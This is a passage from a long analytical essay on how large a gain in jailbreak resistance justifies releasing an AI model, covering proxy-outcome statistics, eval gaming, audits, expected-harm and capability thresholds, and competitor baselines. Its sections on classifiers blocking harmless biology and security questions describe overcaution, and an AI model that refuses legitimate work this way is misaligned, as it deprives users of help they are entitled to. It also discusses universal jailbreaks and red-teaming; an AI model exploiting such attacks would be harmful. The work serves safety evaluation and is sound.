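- C, the covariance of the true effects, which equals √(R² × V_S × V_Y);
- σ = 1, the standard error of the eval result for the new change;
- z, which is 1.28 for a tolerated risk of 10% and 1.645 for 5%.

The log contains noisy estimates of the true effects, so the company first has to subtract the variance that comes from measurement error. The measured eval effects have a variance of about 5, of which 1 is error, leaving 4. The measured outcome effects have a variance of about 0.18, of which 0.09 is error, leaving 0.09. The covariance needs no correction if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, as they should be when the eval and the A/B test use different data.

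The uncertainty in the new eval result has to go back in, because the company will see only a noisy measurement of the new change. If that measurement is x, and true effects follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected effect on the outcome is

m(x) = μ_Y + b(x − μ_S), where b = C / (V_S + σ²),

and the variance around it is

v = V_Y − C² / (V_S + σ²).

The risk that the change brings no benefit is the part of this distribution at or below zero. It equals the tolerated risk when the expected effect is exactly z standard deviations above zero, so that m(x) = z√v. Solving for x gives the threshold:

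s* = μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y) / b.

In the example, C is about 0.465, b is 0.465/5 = 0.093, v is 0.0468 and √v is 0.216. With a tolerated risk of 10%,

s* = 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) / 0.093 ≈ 2.94 points.

A change that gains 2.94 points on the eval has an expected benefit of about 0.28 points and a 10% chance of no benefit. For a change that gains one point, the chance of no benefit is about 33%. The expected benefit is zero at an eval gain of −0.04, so a company that relied on expected benefit alone would ship almost any change that did not lower the score.

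The rule rejects changes that score below −3.02, because they have less than a 10% chance of helping. Changes that score between −3.02 and the threshold for shipping go to an A/B test. The rule ships 14% of changes, rejects 6% and tests 80%. Only 4.9% of the shipped changes bring no benefit, because most shipped changes score well above the threshold.

If the company skipped the noise correction, it would treat the noise in its A/B tests as real scatter and set the threshold at about 5.1 points instead of 2.94. It would then test many changes that it could safely have shipped without testing.

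Estimating the line from a small log can make the rule too strict or too lax. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% limit, rules estimated from logs of 200 changes broke the limit 13% of the time, and rules from logs of 100 did so 20% of the time. In the worst case, 16.8% of shipped changes brought no benefit. A company can't tell from its own log whether its rule breaks the limit, and few developers of safeguards will have even 100 comparable changes.

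### Requiring a benefit worth having

The formula so far asks only for a benefit above zero, and 0.001 points would count. To require a minimum worthwhile benefit d, replace μ_Y in the formula with μ_Y − d:

s*(d) = μ_S + (z√v − μ_Y + d) / b.

With d = 0.1 points, the threshold in the example rises to about 4.02 points, and the share of changes that exceed it falls from 14% to about 6%. The formula with d and the 4.02 figure are additions to Schultzberg's example. The idea has precedents in medicine. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* defines the threshold as the effect that predicts a statistically significant or clinically meaningful result, and *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes a weaker version that requires only confidence that the treatment does no harm.

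Each extra 0.1 points of required benefit raises the threshold by 0.1/b, or about 1.08 points on the eval. When the link between proxy and outcome is weaker, b is smaller, so a meaningful benefit requires a larger gain on the eval. The next table shows how the threshold changes. The last column and the 5% figures for errors of 0.5 and 2 points are new calculations from the same formula.

| R² | Error in the eval result (points) | Any benefit, 10% risk | Any benefit, 5% risk | Benefit of at least 0.1 points, 10% risk |
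|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 4.84 | 6.28 | 6.36 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.94 | 3.79 | 4.02 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 2.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.36 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.18 | 6.75 | 6.90 |

The tolerated risk affects the required gain about as much as the other inputs do. The colorectal study used a 95% prediction band, which leaves a 2.5% chance of no benefit at the threshold. At that level of risk, the support agent would need a gain of about 4.5 points instead of 2.94.

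More testing of the new version can lower the threshold only to 2.16, even with no measurement error, because changes that score equally well on the eval differ in their effect on users. Halving the error from 1 point to 0.5 takes four times as many test questions and lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36. The developer's jailbreak test, with 1,000 attempts per version, had an error of about 1.2 points, so it would already have most of the useful precision in a case like this one.

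The developer's fall of five points isn't comparable with the 2.94 in the table, because that figure was calculated from inputs for an imaginary support agent, and a jailbreak rate would need its own. The straight line is also a doubtful assumption for misuse. Schultzberg notes that his model values every point on the eval equally, which would be wrong if quality had a ceiling or if users noticed only large improvements. With persistent misusers, a fall from 10% to 5% may prevent almost no misuse, while a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% may prevent a good deal. A developer would therefore probably have to measure relative changes or fit a curve for each group.

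### A test on news headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on the 183 headline changes for which a language model's clarity ratings had barely predicted clicks. The changes come from a public archive of tests in which the news site Upworthy showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. He left out tests from a period when the randomization had failed, and had the model rate each headline five times.

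Both measurements were fairly precise. An estimated 93% of the variation in measured eval effects and 74% of the variation in measured click effects was real. But because the R² was only 0.023, the threshold at a 10% tolerated risk was 134 points. No headline could gain that much on the 0 to 100 rating scale, so the rule required an A/B test for every change.

A simplified formula shows why. If the average change does nothing and the proxy has no measurement error, the threshold is

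z × √((1 − R²) / R²)

standard deviations of the proxy effects. At a 10% risk that is 0.4 standard deviations for an R² of 0.9, about 1.0 for 0.6, and 8.4 for 0.023. With a weak proxy, the rule asks for an impossible gain and so falls back on measuring the outcome. This is a useful property, since it means that a developer who applies the rule honestly to a poor proxy will not release anything on the strength of it.

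The judge in the headline result rated only clarity, so language models may still be useful for predicting clicks. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used the same archive to study language models as stand-ins for human readers. The models' raw outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, but calibrating them against human data recovered the full effect.

Schultzberg discusses commercial outcomes, such as clicks and resolved support tickets, but not misuse, so applying his rule to jailbreak rates is only a proposal. The closest substitute for the missing misuse records is OpenAI's comparison of failure rates in tests and in real traffic, which gave a rough R² of 0.35. Putting that value into the simplified formula gives a threshold of about 1.7 standard deviations, which only about 4% of changes would exceed. The data covered only three model updates,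 so this threshold is little more than an illustration.

### Unlike changes and selected records

The calculation assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Two safeguards can lower the jailbreak rate equally but have different effects on misuse. Schultzberg simulated two kinds of product change, with an R² of 0.72 for one and 0.02 for the other. Pooling them gave an R² of 0.27, which describes neither kind. With a 5% limit, 9.8% of the second kind of change met the pooled threshold and shipped, and 10.6% of those brought no benefit. When calculated separately, the threshold for the second kind was 13.5 points, and all of those changes would have gone to an A/B test.

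A developer could fix the classes in advance and check that they all have the same slope, but neither precaution helps if nobody knows the classes exist. In another simulation, a fifth of the changes belonged to a hidden group with a weaker link between eval and outcome. The estimated R² for the mixture was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of the shipped changes brought no benefit, compared with a limit of 10%.

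Medical researchers face the same problem with new classes of drug. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Poad, Khan and colleagues, 2022) investigated earlier findings that a surrogate's validity may depend on the type of treatment. In *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, Burzykowski calls applying the model to a new treatment a "leap of faith" and wants biological arguments alongside the statistical ones. A developer who introduces a new kind of safeguard would need similar support, such as evidence that it stops persistent attackers by the same mechanism as earlier safeguards.

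Developers tend to release only the safeguard changes that did well in red-teaming, so only those will have a misuse outcome. Correcting for noise can then make the link between eval scores and misuse look perfect, even though the narrower range of scores would by itself make it look weaker. In Schultzberg's example, the true R² is 0.6, the true effects have a variance of 1 and the measurement errors have a variance of 0.5. If the log holds only changes that scored above average, the variance of their measured eval effects is about 0.55 instead of 1.5. Subtracting the error variance of 0.5 leaves 0.05. Dividing by such a small number gives an R² of about 2.4, which is impossible, and the standard repair is to set it to 1. The company would then set its threshold far too low. Statisticians can correct for the selection if they know the rule that decided which changes entered the log, but if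 a safety team decided informally, there may be no rule to recover.

Errors shared by the two measurements can also make a proxy look better than it is. In the simulations, when errors in the eval and the outcome had a correlation of 0.5, an R² of 0.6 appeared as 0.98, and the share of shipped changes that had no benefit rose from 5.2% to 11.6%. Errors could be correlated in this way if a developer measured the jailbreak rate and misuse on overlapping conversations. Burzykowski shows that the danger is greater for rare events, because noise in the outcome can then obscure the real differences between even large trials.

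### Optimising against the proxy

A team that knows the threshold has a reason to aim for it. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a safeguard that make no difference, and measure each with a standard error of one point. The best version will appear to gain about 1.9 points on average. The formula is designed for one change drawn at random, so its threshold is too low for the best of 20. Testing that version again on new attacks would remove most of this bias.

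Testing a safeguard with new attacks of the same kind will not reveal that it has improved only against that kind of attack. For example, if engineers train a model to refuse the disguises the red team uses most often, the jailbreak rate will fall by a real and repeatable amount. But if misusers rarely use those disguises, the old relationship between the jailbreak rate and misuse no longer applies, and the threshold derived from it no longer predicts a benefit.

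A proxy gain can also fail to predict a benefit when users adapt to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses products whose users change what they ask in response to the model they are given. For these products, a comparison on a fixed set of prompts estimates something different from a live experiment and cannot by itself predict the live result. Unlike most customers, attackers adapt in order to defeat the model's safeguards, so the gap between a fixed test and real use may well be larger for jailbreaks.

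Schultzberg simulated a company whose engineers start to exploit the eval. From the seventh period onwards, true eval gains above two points brought progressively less benefit and eventually did harm. The company still shipped about 19 of 150 changes in each period, but about six of those (31%) now brought no benefit. Its rule was meant to limit that share to 10%. In those later periods, any rule for shipping changes based on the eval alone would have carried at least a 21% risk that a shipped change brought no benefit.

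### Losing the outcome data

The company in the simulation had little chance of noticing the problem because it ran A/B tests only on changes with middling scores. Most of the damage came from high-scoring changes, which it shipped without measuring their effect on users. Monitoring the A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Schultzberg proves that, in general, results from the tested changes are consistent with any failure rate from zero to 100% among changes shipped without a test.

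Schultzberg's remedy is a random audit, in which the company runs A/B tests on a random sample of the changes it would have shipped on the eval alone. Because the sample is random, it represents all of those changes. In the support-agent example, the audited changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and if they persistently fall short, the eval has stopped working. When the simulated company audited 40% of such changes, it detected the problem 96% of the time, typically three or four periods after the problem began, and then went back to testing every change. He leaves open how many changes a company should audit.

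Auditing a change to a customer-support agent does little harm. The developer releases the change as planned but keeps a small group of customers on the old version for a while, which leaves a few complaints unresolved. If the outcome being measured is help with a mass-casualty attack, the developer would knowingly leave some users with weaker safeguards. The people most at risk are the potential victims, who may not be users and have not agreed to take part. Medical researchers usually justify a randomized trial by real uncertainty about which treatment is better. That justification is weaker here, because audits are for changes that clear the threshold, and those are the changes the developer is least uncertain about.

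This objection is not decisive. Doctors were confident about heart drugs before the CAST trial, in which patients fared better on a placebo. A safeguard that lowers the jailbreak rate could also do harm, and nobody might notice without a comparison. Audits seem easy to defend for spam or petty fraud, where an error does less harm and the developer can reverse it.

Audits that give new safeguards to only some users would not work for the gravest harms, even if they were acceptable. Suppose the old version leads to one grave incident every two years, and the developer gives the new safeguards to half its users. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the safeguards halve the rate, it would need to see about 37 incidents among users of the old version. With only half the users on the old version, that would take roughly 150 years. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot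 run an audit at all, because it no longer controls which version people use or whether they keep the safeguards.

Some designs avoid withholding a safeguard. A developer that introduces new safeguards in stages could choose the order at random and compare users who already have them with those still waiting. It could also give the audited group the new safeguards plus an extra layer of review, and measure how much misuse the extra layer stops. Nobody would get less protection than the developer had planned. Either design would need an outcome common enough to count, such as confirmed attempts at fraud or harmful answers in real conversations. The threshold would apply to that outcome, and the developer would need separate evidence that safeguards that reduce fraud also hinder someone building a weapon.

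## Turning a predicted benefit into a release decision

Suppose the developer has records of past safeguard changes, and the proxy gain from its new safeguards exceeds the surrogate threshold effect, so it can confidently predict that they will reduce misuse of a given model. It still doesn't know whether to release the new version, which is a different model and may do more damage when its safeguards fail.

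Expected harm is the number of attempts (a), times the share that succeed (q), times the average harm from a success (h). To keep harm where it was, the developer needs

q_new / q_old = (a_old × h_old) / (a_new × h_new).

If the new model quadruples the harm done per successful bypass and attempts stay the same, the success rate has to fall to a quarter of its old value, from 10% to 2.5%, to keep total harm from rising. The developer has only reached 5%, so total harm doubles. If the better model also attracts 50% more attempts, the rate has to fall to about 1.7%.

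These are the rates at which misusers succeed, and for persistent misusers they fall much more slowly than the red team's rate. To cut the share of people who succeed within 500 tries to a quarter, the developer would have to lower the success rate per try from 10% to about 0.058%, more than a 170-fold reduction.

Even then, the developer has only kept harm from rising, so a developer whose old version was already above the risk threshold needs a larger gain.

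### Weighing an unsafe release against a needless delay

Kaur derives a release rule from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The model is either risky or acceptable. Releasing a risky model costs C_unsafe, delaying an acceptable one costs C_delay, and the right decision costs nothing. If p is the probability that the model is risky, given the test results, releasing it has the lower expected cost when

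p × C_unsafe < (1 − p) × C_delay.

Write L for the cost ratio, C_unsafe / C_delay. The condition becomes

p / (1 − p) < 1 / L.

The left-hand side is the odds that the model is risky after testing. These equal the odds before testing, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the results, Λ. The developer should therefore release the model when

Λ < 1 / (L × O).

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is equally likely to be risky or acceptable before testing, Λ must be below 0.01. That means an acceptable model must be more than 100 times as likely as a risky one to produce the observed results. On a fixed test, this takes 915 prompts without a failure if a risky model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. If those rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

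The starting odds matter as much as the costs. With the same cost ratio, a developer who thinks its model has a 90% chance of being risky needs evidence that cuts the odds 900-fold. One who starts at 10% needs an elevenfold cut, and one who starts at 1% needs almost no evidence. A confident developer can thus justify a release with very little testing. This is a good reason for someone else to set the starting odds, perhaps based on how often outside testers have broken that developer's earlier models.

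Under this rule, the tolerated risk in the surrogate threshold effect reflects how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong delay. Releasing is better when p is below 1 / (1 + L), so a tolerated risk of 10% implies that a wrong release is nine times as bad as a wrong delay, and 5% implies 19 times. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad, the tolerated risk is about 1%, which would raise the required gain in the customer-support agent example from 2.94 points to about 5.4. A risk that small lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where the assumption of a bell curve is least reliable.

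A developer usually has more choices than releasing a model or waiting. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $10 million a week, a risky release would cost $3 billion, and there is a 5% chance that the model is risky. Releasing it now has an expected cost of $150 million. Rebuilding the safeguards would remove the risk but take six weeks, at a cost of $60 million in lost benefits. The developer could also spend one week on a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, and rebuild only if the campaign succeeds. The week's delay costs $10 million, the expected cost of missing a risky model is $15 million, and the 14% chance of having to rebuild adds $8.4 million. The total is about $33 million, less than the cost of either releasing now or rebuilding straight away. These figures are invented, but testing first is often the better choice when tests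 cost little compared with the mistakes they prevent.

### What better safeguards cost legitimate users

Refusing harmless requests reduces a model's benefits, as does delaying its release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were good enough for release. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell about 20-fold, from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of difficult, harmless biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

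The value of that trade depends on how many harmless questions and attacks the model receives. Suppose that in a year it receives a million harmless questions of this type and 1,000 attacks. The new classifier prevents about 105 successful attacks and blocks 36,000 more harmless questions, or about 340 for each attack it stops. Almost anyone would accept this if the attacks could lead to mass deaths, but almost nobody should if they would yield only what a textbook contains. Anthropic thinks that training on more harmless biology would probably prevent some of the extra blocks.

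In cybersecurity, excessive refusal can cause harm, because defenders use models to find the flaws that attackers would exploit. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the dangerous requests that its Claude Fable 5 classifiers are meant to stop. The margin includes many harmless requests that the company would prefer to allow but blocks out of caution, and it is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin lowers the jailbreak rate, and a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero. A developer that reports a lower jailbreak rate without the change in harmless refusals has therefore left out a downside of the wider margin.

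### Expected harm as a threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to set a numerical limit on acceptable harm that would apply to every company. For cybercrime, they divide attacks into ten pathways, grouped by the attacker's skill. For each pathway, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average loss. The harm a model adds is the total with the model minus the total without it.

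For password theft through fake messages, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would increase attempts by 20%, and that the extra attempts would succeed 12% of the time. This would add 16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 extra attempts, a cost of $4 million per success, and a 60% success rate, because Mythos Preview completed six out of ten simulated attacks on a company network. This would add $12 billion. The ten pathways together would add $67.9 billion a year.

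They then multiply the harm by a factor for the release condition, which is the form of access the developer grants. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
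| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect the attackers' skill. Vetting excludes nearly all amateurs, but a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate company, so their multiplier is 90 times higher.

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a reference point for acceptable harm. SB 53, a California law on AI safety, counts that amount of property damage as catastrophic. They conclude that, as of June 2026, the risk from public access to the most advanced models was above the acceptable range even with strong ordinary safeguards, and that only internal use was clearly below it. Access for vetted customers might be acceptable if independent audits confirmed that the vetting worked.

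An expected-harm threshold also determines how large the gain must be. To reduce expected harm from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, safeguards must cut the exposure that comes with public access 68-fold.

Anterola and colleagues state that their inputs are illustrative and that nobody should use them for release decisions without independent validation. They adjusted the ten pathways to add up to a published estimate of $500 billion for worldwide cybercrime (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). The multipliers are their own unsourced guesses.

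They are more confident about public access, because the added harm would be $13.6 billion even at the bottom of that interval. But several inputs could be wrong at once. About 73% of the total comes from less skilled attackers, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of defenders using AI against them. It also uses a 60% success rate for attacks on companies, about seven times the 8.4% from multiplying their own estimates for each stage of an attack. If defenders offset all the harm from less skilled attackers and the success rate were 8.4%, the added harm would be about $2.8 billion on the central estimate and $0.55 billion at the bottom of the interval. That combination is extreme, but it shows that the conclusion about public access could change.

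The comparison with $1 billion is also imprecise, as they acknowledge, because the law concerns single incidents and their total comes mostly from small frauds. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, so by this standard developers should have stopped offering public access well before Mythos Preview.

### Why biology has no number

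Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and could not set a threshold. Experts can estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the typical harm, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record of past attacks to check those estimates against. Cybercrime, by contrast, is common enough that surveys and breach reports can correct a bad estimate.

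An attack requires success at every stage from planning to delivery, and models don't help equally with all of them. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If an attacker would already succeed at planning 80% of the time, a model that made planning certain would multiply the overall chance by only 1.25. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, where models already score near the maximum. The main barriers are in the physical work, which the tests barely cover. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and specialised design software may be lowering those barriers.

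Anthropic's trials in which experts use a model to write a plan come closest to testing the whole chain. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's threshold of 2, while the later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Anterola and colleagues can therefore only describe what a threshold would look like. A model might cross it if a simulation combining expert estimates showed that the model at least doubled the chance of success, with the improvement concentrated in the stages that now stop attackers. Until those estimates exist, a developer cannot work out how a lower jailbreak rate would change expected deaths, or how much lower the rate would have to be to justify release.

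### Capability thresholds and harm thresholds

Most companies avoid these difficulties by setting thresholds for what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important vulnerabilities automatically. Google DeepMind's threshold is instead based on harm, and applies when a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

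A big advantage of a capability threshold is that testers can check it before release without knowing how many criminals will try to misuse the model or how patient they are. A developer therefore cannot pass by choosing convenient values for those unknowns. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten simulated network attacks in April 2026, the company classified it as High and introduced safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic had no formal cybersecurity threshold for the result to trigger.

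A capability threshold, however, gives the same result whether a developer plans to publish the weights or let ten employees use the model. It can show that safeguards are necessary, but not how good they have to be. A harm threshold can show both, and it measures cyberattacks and fraud on the same scale. But its result depends on inputs that may be little better than guesses.

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to argue that complete automated attacks matter, then propose a capability test as the trigger for stronger safeguards. The trigger is any success rate distinguishable from zero on the simulated network attack with a fixed computing budget. To prevent one lucky run from triggering it, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This precaution does nothing, because with the interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least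 one success. With one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%. Requiring the lower end to be above 5%, say, would protect against luck, though they would then have to justify choosing 5%.

For release decisions, it seems most sensible to use a capability test to determine when a developer must make a full case for its safeguards, and then to judge that case using an estimate of expected harm, with its uncertainty shown.

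### How developers decide now

Anthropic had promised safeguards that would make its models robust to persistent attempts at misuse. In its 2025 report, the company says it did not set a number for this because a precise target is hard to identify when nobody can estimate the risk of AI-assisted weapons from solid real-world statistics. It instead interpreted the promise qualitatively, as a commitment to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone build such a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in the way.

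The report nevertheless gives a measured gain over an earlier set of classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. The earlier set blocked 93.1% of a collection of attacks and the version intended for release blocked 98.3%, so the share that got through fell fourfold, from 6.9% to 1.7%. Anthropic doesn't say that a fourfold reduction was necessary or sufficient for release. The comparison supports the more modest claim that the new system is at least as strong as one that people had tried hard to break. Even this is uncertain, because the attacks came from testing of an early version and nobody had adapted them to the new one.

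Anthropic also makes a forecast that comes close to a statement of acceptable risk. It expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days, and considers this tolerable because an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. But over a 60-day project, that would still allow 6 to 12 days of access, and a patient attacker could save up questions for those days. Saving them up would help less the more each question depended on the result of the previous experiment.

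In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, with five levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The level depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily criminals can find it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

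A scale like this could correct one of the worst faults of the jailbreak rate, which counts every success equally. If each step were five times as serious, one jailbreak at level 4 would matter as much as 125 at level 1, and a developer who fixed 100 level 1 jailbreaks but introduced one at level 4 would have made the model less safe. But the draft doesn't specify which level should prevent a release, or how far severity must fall to permit one.

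The companies' general frameworks don't specify how large a safety gain would justify a release. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, calls for a compelling argument that the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm has not increased significantly. According to Anterola and colleagues, the policy does not specify in advance which test results would show this. The OpenAI cybersecurity and biology thresholds they quote describe what a model can do and don't include a minimum improvement in safeguards.

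The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) takes a similar approach. Developers who sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act must apply their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the risk and about how well the safeguards work, but the Code doesn't specify its size. The Code also relaxes some duties, such as independent external evaluation, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The required safety gain for these models is zero, which makes sense as long as the older model's risk was acceptable and still is.

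### Cut-offs chosen by convention

Numerical rules, where they exist, often have little justification. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, argues that companies should report both what their models can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. It combines the two results in an example rule, which treats a model as concerning if it answers more than 60% of a set of chemistry questions correctly and complies with more than 20% of dangerous requests. GPT-4o exceeded both thresholds, with 50% compliance. OpenAI's o1 scored about as well on chemistry but complied less than 15% of the time, so it seemed suitable for controlled public access. The article says both thresholds are arbitrary and only illustrative. The 20% threshold gives more weight to a fall in compliance from 21% to 19% than to a fall from 19% to 1%, because only the first crosses it.

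*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a rule that one company used for a marketing assistant. A new version had to pass at least 95% of its safety tests and meet four other requirements, such as speed. The system rejected any version that passed fewer than 66.5% and sent anything in between to the engineers. Maiorano describes 95% as close to zero tolerance, with the remaining 5% allowing for borderline cases. The developer who cut its jailbreak rate from 10% to 5% would just meet the 95% requirement, which its old version would miss. But a pass rate, like a jailbreak rate, means little without a description of the tests. For a marketing assistant, a mistake in the cut-off would probably do little harm.

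A more sophisticated rule takes account of chance. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, built a release test for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. It calculates

ρ = P(p_B < p_A − 0.03),

the probability, given the test results, that the new version's pass rate p_B is more than three percentage points below the old version's rate p_A. Three points is the default for the smallest deterioration worth caring about, and users can change it. If ρ is 0.8 or more, the system blocks the release. If it is between 0.5 and 0.8, a person reviews the case, and below 0.5 this part of the test lets the new version through.

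In simulations where the new version really was worse, the test still allowed its release in 22.2% to 35.1% of cases. A simpler test did worse, at 29.3% to 41.8%, but even the lower error rate is high for anything dangerous. Part of the reason is the cut-off of 0.5, which allows a release when there is a 49% chance of a relevant deterioration. Under the cost-based rule, this cut-off would be right only if a bad release did no more harm than an unnecessary review. Zeloni and colleagues say that an unnecessary review takes some of a consultant's time, while a missed deterioration causes an incident in live use. If the incident were 100 times as harmful as the review, a person should review any version for which ρ is above about 1%.

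The three-point default would also be a poor choice for rare failures. A jailbreak rate could almost quadruple, from 1% to 3.9%, without counting as a relevant deterioration.

### Releasing with a plan to respond

A developer can release a model whose safeguards may eventually fail if it can repair them in time. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues releases a model only if its estimated risk is below a threshold T. The red team keeps testing the model after release, and if risk is projected to exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

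Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, but they check it against a simulation of a universal jailbreak that removes all protection. Misuse attempts start at random times, and the safeguards slow each one until the jailbreak appears. Everyone still working on a project then speeds up to the pace they would have had with an unprotected model. With the example inputs, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak, so a developer who reacts within one month has two months to spare.

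However, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, and the developer may not know about it then. If a small group kept the method secret and the developer took ten weeks to notice, a month of repairs would end after the three months had passed. Repairs also can't take back answers that misusers have already received.

A gain made before release gives the developer more time to respond if the safeguards fail. Suppose that T is ten successful attacks a year, and that the risk is two at release but rises steadily after the safeguards fail, reaching ten in three months. If the risk at release had been eight, the same rate of increase would have taken it past ten in about three weeks, before a developer that needs a month could fix the problem. The minimum gain therefore depends partly on how fast the developer can detect and fix a jailbreak, and a developer that responds slowly needs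 stronger safeguards at release.

Anthropic's 2025 plan resembles this one. The company promises to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if it learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards. It can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, although deploying it may take days. It expects to need weeks or months to respond to attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness.

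A response plan does not protect against harm that happens quickly, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open. It also offers no protection once a developer has published the weights, so the safeguards on an open-weight model would have to be good enough at release to last as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### When competitors have weaker safeguards

The harm that a release adds depends on what misusers could already do with other companies' models, and companies disagree about how to count this. OpenAI's framework accounts for it by considering marginal risk. Anthropic also uses a moving baseline in its severity scale. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software vulnerability Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

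Other baselines are fixed to a past year. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 report measures harm against a world with the tools of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a developer's model doesn't look safer just because a rival released one carelessly.

The case for judging a model by its marginal risk is that withholding it protects nobody if misusers can get the same help elsewhere, and legitimate users lose the benefits. This is hard to dispute when the alternative is an open-weight model that is just as useful for the same crime, since nobody can withdraw it. In the cost-based rule, the cost of an unsafe release would then be close to zero, and almost any benefit would justify releasing the model.

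The argument is much weaker when the alternative is another company's product. In the earlier example, 100 misusers spend an average of 50 days on an attempt. If two companies offer models with equally weak safeguards, and either model allows success in 70 days, about 25 misusers succeed each year, compared with about two if neither model existed. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, so each model's marginal risk is zero, even though together they cause about 23 successes a year. If both companies use this as an excuse, neither will improve its safeguards.

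Small steps create a similar problem. If each company's threshold is ten additional successes a year and each new release adds eight compared with the models already available, five releases add 40 successes a year without any company breaking its own rule.

Anterola and colleagues worry about such a race to the bottom and propose a minimum standard that all companies would have to meet, though each could be stricter. This would remove the excuse, because the other company would have to improve too. They concede that nobody could enforce such a standard at present. SB 53, for instance, penalises a company only for breaking its own framework, not for falling below a common standard.

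Until there is such a minimum, a developer could calculate the risk twice, once against the models misusers can reach today and once against a fixed date before any of those models existed. The first figure indicates whether holding the model back would prevent harm now. The second includes the harm the companies are jointly responsible for. A developer that meets its threshold only on the first figure is using its competitors' weak safeguards to justify its own.
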